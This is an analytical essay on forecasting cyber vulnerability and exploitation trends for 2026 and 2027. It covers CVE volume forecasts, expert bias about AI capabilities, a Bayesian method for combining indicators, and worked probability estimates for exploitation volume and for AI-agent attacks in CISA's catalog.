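FIRST (2025) made a good forecast of the number of CVEs published in 2025. About 47,800 came out that year, 20% more than in 2024, according to the monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). FIRST's forecast was much closer to that total than assuming no growth (39,700) or repeating 2024's growth (55,700). CVEForecast was closer still, but its forecast was made when part of the year was already over.

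Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) calls FIRST's prediction "bang on", though the total was only 28 below the upper limit of FIRST's range. FIRST's Éireann Leverett told the magazine that the median should ideally have fallen on New Year's Eve, and FIRST changed its method to allow a lopsided range, because the number of CVEs is more likely to rise than to fall.

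In February, FIRST (2026) forecast a range for the number of CVEs published in 2026 that was almost ten times as wide as the previous year's. A security team could hardly plan with a range that wide, and it will probably still turn out too narrow. The total will stay within it only if fewer than about 8,300 more CVEs are published after December 5, or 320 a day. November's average was 574 a day. At that pace, the year's total will be about 124,000, more than twice FIRST's central estimate. FIRST had given a total this high a 5% to 10% chance.

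Gamblin had already written in May that FIRST's forecast was failing, with publications 46% above it. But he compared them with a yearly total of 43,757, while the median in FIRST's release was 59,427. A third of that median is about 19,800, and 20,293 CVEs came out from January to April, so the forecast was almost exactly right for the first four months. The surge came after that, with the monthly total rising from 5,649 in April to 17,223 in November.

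The revision failed because it left out the effect of AI-assisted auditing, which Gamblin himself had written would become significant in the second half of the year. His model only continued the existing pattern. He attributed the growth up to April mainly to record-keeping. GitHub had published 4,313 CVEs in four months, up from 785 a year earlier, partly by giving numbers to flaws it had already described elsewhere. He expected this to level off and projected 5,593 CVEs for November, less than a third of the actual number.

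By November, AI had become the main explanation. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck as saying it was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". FIRST's outlook for 2027, also from February, has a median of 51,018, which three months at November's pace would exceed.

A forecast can be right about the number of CVEs and still be wrong about the number of attacks. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports an October comparison by Cisco's threat intelligence unit, which found that CVEs had risen 105% from a year earlier while additions to CISA's catalog of exploited flaws had risen 37%. A forecaster who predicted the rise in CVEs exactly and assumed exploitation would grow at the same rate would have expected 50% more additions than there were. Microsoft's October release listed 1,415 vulnerabilities, of which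 attackers had exploited one.

Gamblin's claim that "volume does not equal burden" therefore holds up better than his totals. He had projected that only 0.6% of GitHub's new CVEs would be in CISA's catalog or have an EPSS score above 10%. But the 37% rise is larger than the 12% to 20% yearly changes that defenders might treat as normal variation.

### Do capability forecasts run slow and damage forecasts run fast?

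The record appears to show that experts underestimate what AI will soon be able to do and overestimate how much harm will follow. The recent capability forecasts support the first part. Both of AISI's trends were too slow, and so were NCSC's judgments about automation and about movement through networks. If each miss had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four being too slow would be 1 in 16, or about 6%.

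However, those four misses are not independent. AISI's two estimates were too low because of the same few models, and the advances behind those models also helped produce the automated attacks that NCSC thought unlikely. If the four misses amount to two separate surprises, the chance is 1 in 4. Experts on biology and on software tasks also underestimated AI, which adds some support from outside cybersecurity, though they were watching the same general progress.

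The older forecasts erred in the opposite direction. The hopes of 2016 and the automated hacking expected in 2018 were both years too early. Forecasters may have expected too much progress while it was slow and too little after it sped up, as people do when they assume recent trends will continue. If so, forecasts will again be too early when progress slows, but nothing in the record shows when that will be.

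The evidence that damage forecasts tend to be too high is weaker. Forecasts from Panetta and Gartner and Google's zero-day forecast were too high, while McAfee's was too low. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least three of four forecasts would be too high 31% of the time (5 in 16). The RAND crowd's forecast, the only damage forecast here with a probability attached, gave a low probability and turned out well.

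Selective memory also makes past forecasts harder to judge. People remember warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" because the name was memorable and the attack never came, but few remember who warned in 2015 that ransomware would shut hospitals, because that became ordinary news. Damage forecasts also tend to name extreme events, which usually don't happen even when the probabilities are sound, so the failure of an event given a 5% chance to occur isn't a sign that the forecast was exaggerated.

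The sample can support one modest correction, which is to raise the high end of year-ahead capability forecasts. After nine months, AI's cyber horizon was about one doubling beyond AISI's faster trend, so the range should leave room for at least that much extra. The central estimate should not move much. The record gives no good reason to lower estimates of exploitation or harm across the board. Someone who had done so in 2016, after years of failed warnings, would have agreed with McAfee's forecast for ransomware, which proved too low.

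## Combining the evidence into a probability

Past exploitation, early indicators and the record of earlier forecasts each support part of an estimate for 2027. The mathematics of combining them is simple, but it is hard to avoid counting the same evidence twice or giving it too much weight.

### The procedure

1. Choose one question, and write down its source, threshold and rules for doubtful cases before looking at new data.
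2. Start from the outcome series, which is the past record of whatever the question counts. For volume, this is Google's monthly count. The speed question has no starting point until someone computes the Zero Day Clock's median for 2025 under the same rules.
3. Adjust for each indicator, by estimating how much more probable it is if the answer will be Yes than if it will be No.
4. Correct for shared sources, so that several accounts of one event don't count several times.
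5. State a range, by repeating the calculation with the weakest assumption set high and then low.
6. Set dates for revision. Good dates for these questions are the end of January 2027, when the 2026 totals are complete, and the end of September, a year after Google's study.

If a forecast has no threshold, a reader can't work out how far a later observation should raise or lower it. Koch, for example, expects partly autonomous reconnaissance within 6 to 18 months, but gives no probability and doesn't say how much of it would fulfill the forecast.

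### What each indicator is worth

| Indicator | Lead time | Closeness to the event | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation counts | None, and evidence arrives late | Very close for volume | Better detection raises them |
| Time-to-exploit figures | None | Very close for speed | The mix of zero-days and n-days changes them |
| Benchmarks | 7 to 18 months | Far | Most tests have no defenders |
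| Attacker access and tool installations | 3 to 11 months | Middle | Legitimate testers install the same tools |
| Disclosures and bug bounty finds | Weeks to months | Middle | They grow with defenders' effort |
| Threat intelligence | None to a few months | Very close for autonomy | Marketing inflates claims, and investigators miss cases |
| Expert forecasts | Depends on the question | Usually far | Experts read the same reports |
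| Patching speed | None | Middle | Well-run organizations are likelier to measure it |

Each weight in the next table is a limit on the likelihood ratio. High-weight evidence may multiply or divide the odds by up to 4, medium-weight evidence by up to 2, and low-weight evidence by up to 1.3. These limits are judgments, and most observations should move the odds by less.

| Indicator | Volume | Speed | Autonomy | Harm |
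|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation counts | High: the same or a similar series | Low: a count has no delays in it | Low: the lists don't record AI use | Low: they count flaws, not victims |
| Time-to-exploit figures | Low: attackers can get faster without exploiting more | High: the same measure | Low: ordinary scripts are fast too | Low: a fast attack can do little damage |
| Benchmarks | Low: exploitation grows much more slowly than capability | Medium: models are good at exploiting known flaws | Medium: agents need the skill first | Low: tests have no real victims |
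| Attacker access and tool installations | Low: many attackers reuse old flaws | Medium: free tools save exploit-writing time | High: attackers must have agents to use them | Medium: more operators can reach more victims |
| Disclosures and bug bounty finds | Medium: attackers have more flaws to choose from | Low: more flaws needn't mean faster attacks | Low: defenders make most of the finds | Low: attackers ignore most flaws |
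| Threat intelligence | Low: most reported agent attacks used old weaknesses | Low: single cases don't give a median | High: it supplies the qualifying cases | High: Mandiant's own cases decide the answer |
| Expert forecasts | Low: they predict growth but not this count | Low: few address delays | Low: they soon go out of date | Low: loss forecasts are mostly about fraud |
| Patching speed | Low: one victim is enough for a flaw to count | Low: the first attack can come before most patching | Low: agents can attack whoever is left | Medium: it changes which attacks succeed |

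How much weight each kind of evidence should get depends on the time horizon as well as the question. Exploitation counts are the best guide to volume in 2027 because each year's count is usually related to the previous year's. Benchmarks become more useful for forecasting autonomy in 2028 because, at a delay of 7 to 18 months, an ability that models show in December 2026 should appear in real attacks between July 2027 and June 2028. If a model now beat a simulated network with active defenders, a likelihood ratio of 2 would be reasonable for autonomy in 2028, perhaps 1.4 for autonomy in 2027, and hardly more than 1.1 for volume in 2027.

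### Updating on evidence, and on copies of it

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability that agents run at least a tenth of attacks on software flaws by the end of 2026. These are odds of 0.25. Google then describes exploit_agent, which deserves a likelihood ratio of about 2:

0.25 × 2 = 0.5, or 33%.

Otto and Riley covered Google's report on the day it came out. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, followed a day later. A forecaster who read all three stories and treated each as independent evidence would get

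0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or 67%.

The forecast has doubled, although there is still only one exposed server. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the forecaster should estimate how probable each new report is given the ones already used. Once Google had published its report, other outlets were almost certain to cover it whether or not agents were common, so their stories have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

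Amazon's case overlaps only partly with Google's, because it involved a different server and different victims. By itself, it would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. But someone who knows about exploit_agent already knows that careless operators run such systems, so a second case is less surprising even if agents are rare. The chance of seeing a second case might be 85% with a broad shift and 60% without one, a ratio of 1.4. Using both cases then gives a probability of 41%, compared with 47% if they were independent.

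A diagram helps when there are many indicators. Murray and colleagues represent their attack scenarios as a Bayesian network, in which arrows connect each factor to the factors that depend on it. A forecaster can draw a similar diagram, with an arrow from each original source to every report that relies on it, and then count each source once.

### Illustration: the volume of exploitation in 2027

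The volume question resolves Yes if Google counts at least 254 exploited flaws for 2027, or about 21 a month. The rate from January to August 2026 was 17.6 a month.

If that rate holds, the 2027 count will be about 211. The actual number could differ because the underlying rate is uncertain and because some years are luckier than others. Allowing for exploited flaws that come in clusters, the standard deviation is

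√((211 × √(2/141))² + 2 × 211) ≈ 32.

The threshold is 43 above 211, or 1.3 standard deviations, so the chance of reaching it is about 10%. But Google published the 2026 figure only a month after the period ended, and investigators will probably find more cases, so the table uses 15%.

The count could also grow in line with disclosures. About 7,600 CVEs a month came out from January to August, and 17,223 came out in November. If disclosures stay at November's level through 2027 and attackers exploit the same share of them, exploitation will rise by a factor of 2.26, to about 40 flaws a month. Both assumptions are doubtful. In September, according to Greig, experts projected 96,000 CVEs for the whole of 2026, and the total had passed 109,000 by December 5. Exploitation has also grown more slowly than disclosures. In Talos's October comparison, CVEs had risen 105% and additions to CISA's catalog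 only 37%. If that relationship continues, the factor of 2.26 shrinks to

2.26^(ln 1.37 / ln 2.05) ≈ 1.43,

which gives about 25 flaws a month.

Google's rate could instead repeat its recent growth. It rose by a factor of 1.67 over the ten months between the midpoints of 2025 and early 2026. The middle of 2027 is 14 months after the second midpoint, so the same pace gives

17.6 × 1.67^(14/10) ≈ 36 a month.

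Finally, the rate could fall, as zero-day exploitation did after the high of 2023.

| Case | Flaws a month | Count for 2027 | Chance of 254 or more | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls halfway back to the 2025 rate | 14.1 | 169 | 1% | 15% |
| Holds | 17.6 | 211 | 15% | 35% |
| Partly follows disclosures | 25.2 | 302 | 80% | 25% |
| Fully follows disclosures | 39.8 | 478 | 99% | 5% |
| Repeats its recent growth | 36.1 | 433 | 97% | 20% |

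The weighted average is about 50%, based on weights that are judgments. Woollacott reports that Google's researchers expect both disclosures and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term, which is a reason to give the growth cases half of the total weight. But much of the recent growth came in August, when Google counted 22 zero-days. If its eight-month average of 11 a month includes August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, not far above the 2025 average of 8.

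The 50% can now be adjusted for evidence from after August or from other sources. SecPod's *What Attackers Actually Exploited* reports that CISA added 75 flaws to its catalog from April to June, or 25 a month. 0dayNews' *Free KEV & CVE API* counts 44 added in the 30 days to December 3. A ratio of 1.5 seems reasonable for this increase, given that CISA sometimes adds batches of old flaws, which Google's count would exclude, and that the catalog's growth has already helped to set the third case in the table. Rapid7's modest figures for July to September lower the probability, with a ratio of about 0.8. The agent attacks that investigators reported in November mostly used old weaknesses, so their ratio is 1.1. The autumn's record disclosures need no ratio because two of the cases already include them.

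0.99 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 1.1 ≈ 1.31, or 57%

The weakest assumption is the 20% weight on repeated growth, which is based on a single jump. If that weight were zero and "holds" had 55%, the forecast would be 40%. If repeated growth had 40% and "holds" had 15%, it would be 72%. The forecast is 57%, with a range of 40% to 72%, provided Google publishes a comparable figure.

In two of the cases, the count grows only because there are more disclosures, so 57% is not the probability that AI agents will have changed exploitation.

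### Illustration: agents in the KEV catalog

The autonomy question resolves yes only if there is public evidence that attackers' agents exploited ten of the flaws CISA adds to its catalog in 2027.

By early December 2026, three entries had public evidence of exploitation by agents. Two of them, which CISA listed on August 27, came from the Hugging Face incident and would not count. To exploit one of these, a Linux kernel flaw, the agents downloaded a public exploit and adapted it to the machine they were on, according to *CISA Adds Linux Kernel + JFrog Artifactory CVEs to KEV* (Hayes, 2026). Only the third, the MONAI Label flaw, counts, which makes one qualifying entry in the hundred days after August 27, or about four a year.

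That rate depends on how many listed flaws agents exploit and how often anyone finds out:

qualifying entries = entries that agents exploit × chance that someone recognizes and reports it.

Nobody knows how many listed flaws agents exploited in 2026, or the chance that each case was recognized. If that chance was 10%, one qualifying entry implies that agents exploited about ten listed flaws in those hundred days, or roughly 40 a year. If it was 5%, they exploited twice as many. Choosing between these estimates doesn't affect the forecast, which depends only on how much each factor changes in 2027.

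Recognition could easily get worse. A single password would have hidden the evidence in the MONAI Label case, and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google expects agent frameworks to become stealthier. But many more investigators now know what to look for.

Each cell below gives the expected number of qualifying entries in 2027 and the Poisson probability of at least ten. The percentages in the headings and first column are weights.

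| Agents' use in 2027 | Recognition halves (40%) | Recognition stays the same (40%) | Recognition doubles (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in autumn 2026 (35%) | 2 entries, under 1% | 4 entries, 1% | 8 entries, 28% |
| Three times as much (40%) | 6 entries, 8% | 12 entries, 76% | 24 entries, over 99% |
| Six times as much (25%) | 12 entries, 76% | 24 entries, over 99% | 48 entries, over 99% |

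The weighted average is 46%. It includes a sixfold increase because ARTEX has spread and past forecasts have tended to underestimate how fast capabilities would improve. A sixfold increase is not absurdly high. If recognition is 10% in 2026, it would mean that agents exploit about 240 listed flaws, in a year when CISA would add over 500 at its recent pace. The weights already reflect the ARTEX figures and the government warnings, so the 46% should not be adjusted for them again.

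One exposed server could contain evidence about several flaws. If every report covered two listed flaws, the chance of reaching ten entries would rise from 1% to 5% where the table gives an expected count of 4, and fall from 76% to 71% where it gives 12. The overall forecast would change little.

The starting rate is the weakest assumption because it comes from a single case. The forecast falls to 21% if the true rate in autumn 2026 was two cases a year, and rises to 72% if it was eight. A fair forecast is 46%, with a range of roughly 20% to 70%. With a range this wide, the next few cases should change the forecast a lot.

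### AI-assisted patching as a counterforce

AI could also reduce exploitation by helping defenders close flaws sooner. Its clearest successes so far are in writing patches, but users remain exposed until they install them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a project takes 14 days to write a fix for a privately reported flaw and 7 more to release it, and its users then take 30 days to install it. If AI cuts the writing to 2 days, the total falls from 51 days to 39, but attackers who study the patch still have 30 days to attack users who haven't installed it. Writing patches faster helps much more when attackers already know about the flaw. Searching software for flaws before its release helps even more, which is why VulnCheck judged that giving defenders better models would probably help them more than it would help attackers.

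Evidence that AI shortens exposure would therefore have to come from data on how quickly organizations install patches. The best measure would be the share of internet-facing systems still vulnerable a fixed number of days after a patch, compared with the share for similar flaws before organizations used AI to test and install updates. Hayes reports that a June 2026 CISA directive gives federal agencies 3, 14 or 60 days to patch, depending on the risk, and those deadlines would be natural times to measure.

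Installing patches faster would barely change the volume forecast. Even if it halved the number of victims of every exploited flaw, most of those flaws would still have at least one victim, so Google would still count them.

Faster patching could even push the harm question toward Yes. Suppose Mandiant would otherwise investigate 100 break-ins that began with an exploited flaw, 8 run by AI within hours of a patch and 92 run more slowly by people. If faster patching prevents half of the slow attacks and none of the fast ones, AI's share rises from 8% to 8/54, or 15%, which is above the question's 10% threshold. The question would then resolve as if AI had done more harm, even though total break-ins had fallen from 100 to 54. Anyone who forecasts that share should also report the total number of break-ins.

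### Observations that should change the forecasts

Each ratio is a judgment, and the last column of the table applies it to the 57% forecast for volume or the 46% forecast for autonomy.

| Observation | Question | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google counts 25 or more exploited flaws a month for September to December 2026 | Volume | 3 | 80% |
| Google counts 15 or fewer a month for the same period | Volume | 0.3 | 28% |
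| VulnCheck finds over 300 flaws exploited within a month of publication in the second half of 2026, up from about 200 | Volume | 1.8 | 70% |
| CISA's additions fall back to 25 a month for a full quarter | Volume | 0.6 | 44% |
| The share of exposed systems still unpatched after three days halves | Volume | 0.8 | 51% |
| The same fall in unpatched systems | Autonomy | 0.9 | 43% |
| Five qualifying catalog entries by the end of June 2027 | Autonomy | 4 | 77% |
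| No qualifying entries by the end of March 2027 | Autonomy | 0.3 | 20% |
| CISA begins to record AI involvement in its catalog | Autonomy | 2 | 63% |
| The number of ARTEX consoles that stay online for a month halves | Autonomy | 0.7 | 37% |

For example, the ratio for a first quarter with no qualifying entries can be estimated from the number expected. If 2027 is heading for 12 entries, a quarter should have about three, and the chance of none is e^(−3), or 5%. If the year is heading for only four, the chance is e^(−1), or 37%. Dividing 5% by 37% gives a ratio of 0.14. But growth would put more of the entries late in the year, and reports take months to appear, so 0.3 is safer.

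The rows are not independent. Google's count and CISA's catalog include many of the same flaws, so a forecaster who has applied a ratio of 3 for a rise in one should use perhaps 1.2 for a matching rise in the other.

### Common errors

On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organizations in finance, government, technology, defense, healthcare, energy and other fields. The warning is good evidence that such attacks occur and that several kinds of organization are exposed. It does not show that the attacks are widespread, because one victim in each field would be enough to produce that list.

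The opposite error is to assume that no attacks happened because none were reported. If agents exploit 20 listed flaws in a quarter and investigators have a 5% chance of recognizing each case, the chance that nobody reports any of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Reports also come late. Amazon found the agents' records on September 10 but didn't publish its findings until November 20, so the public had no evidence of the attack for ten weeks.

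Changing a question's definition after making a forecast can seriously distort the result. If the autonomy question included accidents during testing, the starting rate would be about 12 a year instead of 4, and the same calculation would give 84% instead of 46%. Changing the source can have an even larger effect. Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality* counts 446 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, so under that count 2025 would already have passed the volume threshold of 254. A forecaster who comes to think a rule was wrong should still score the existing forecast under that rule and use the new one only for a new question.
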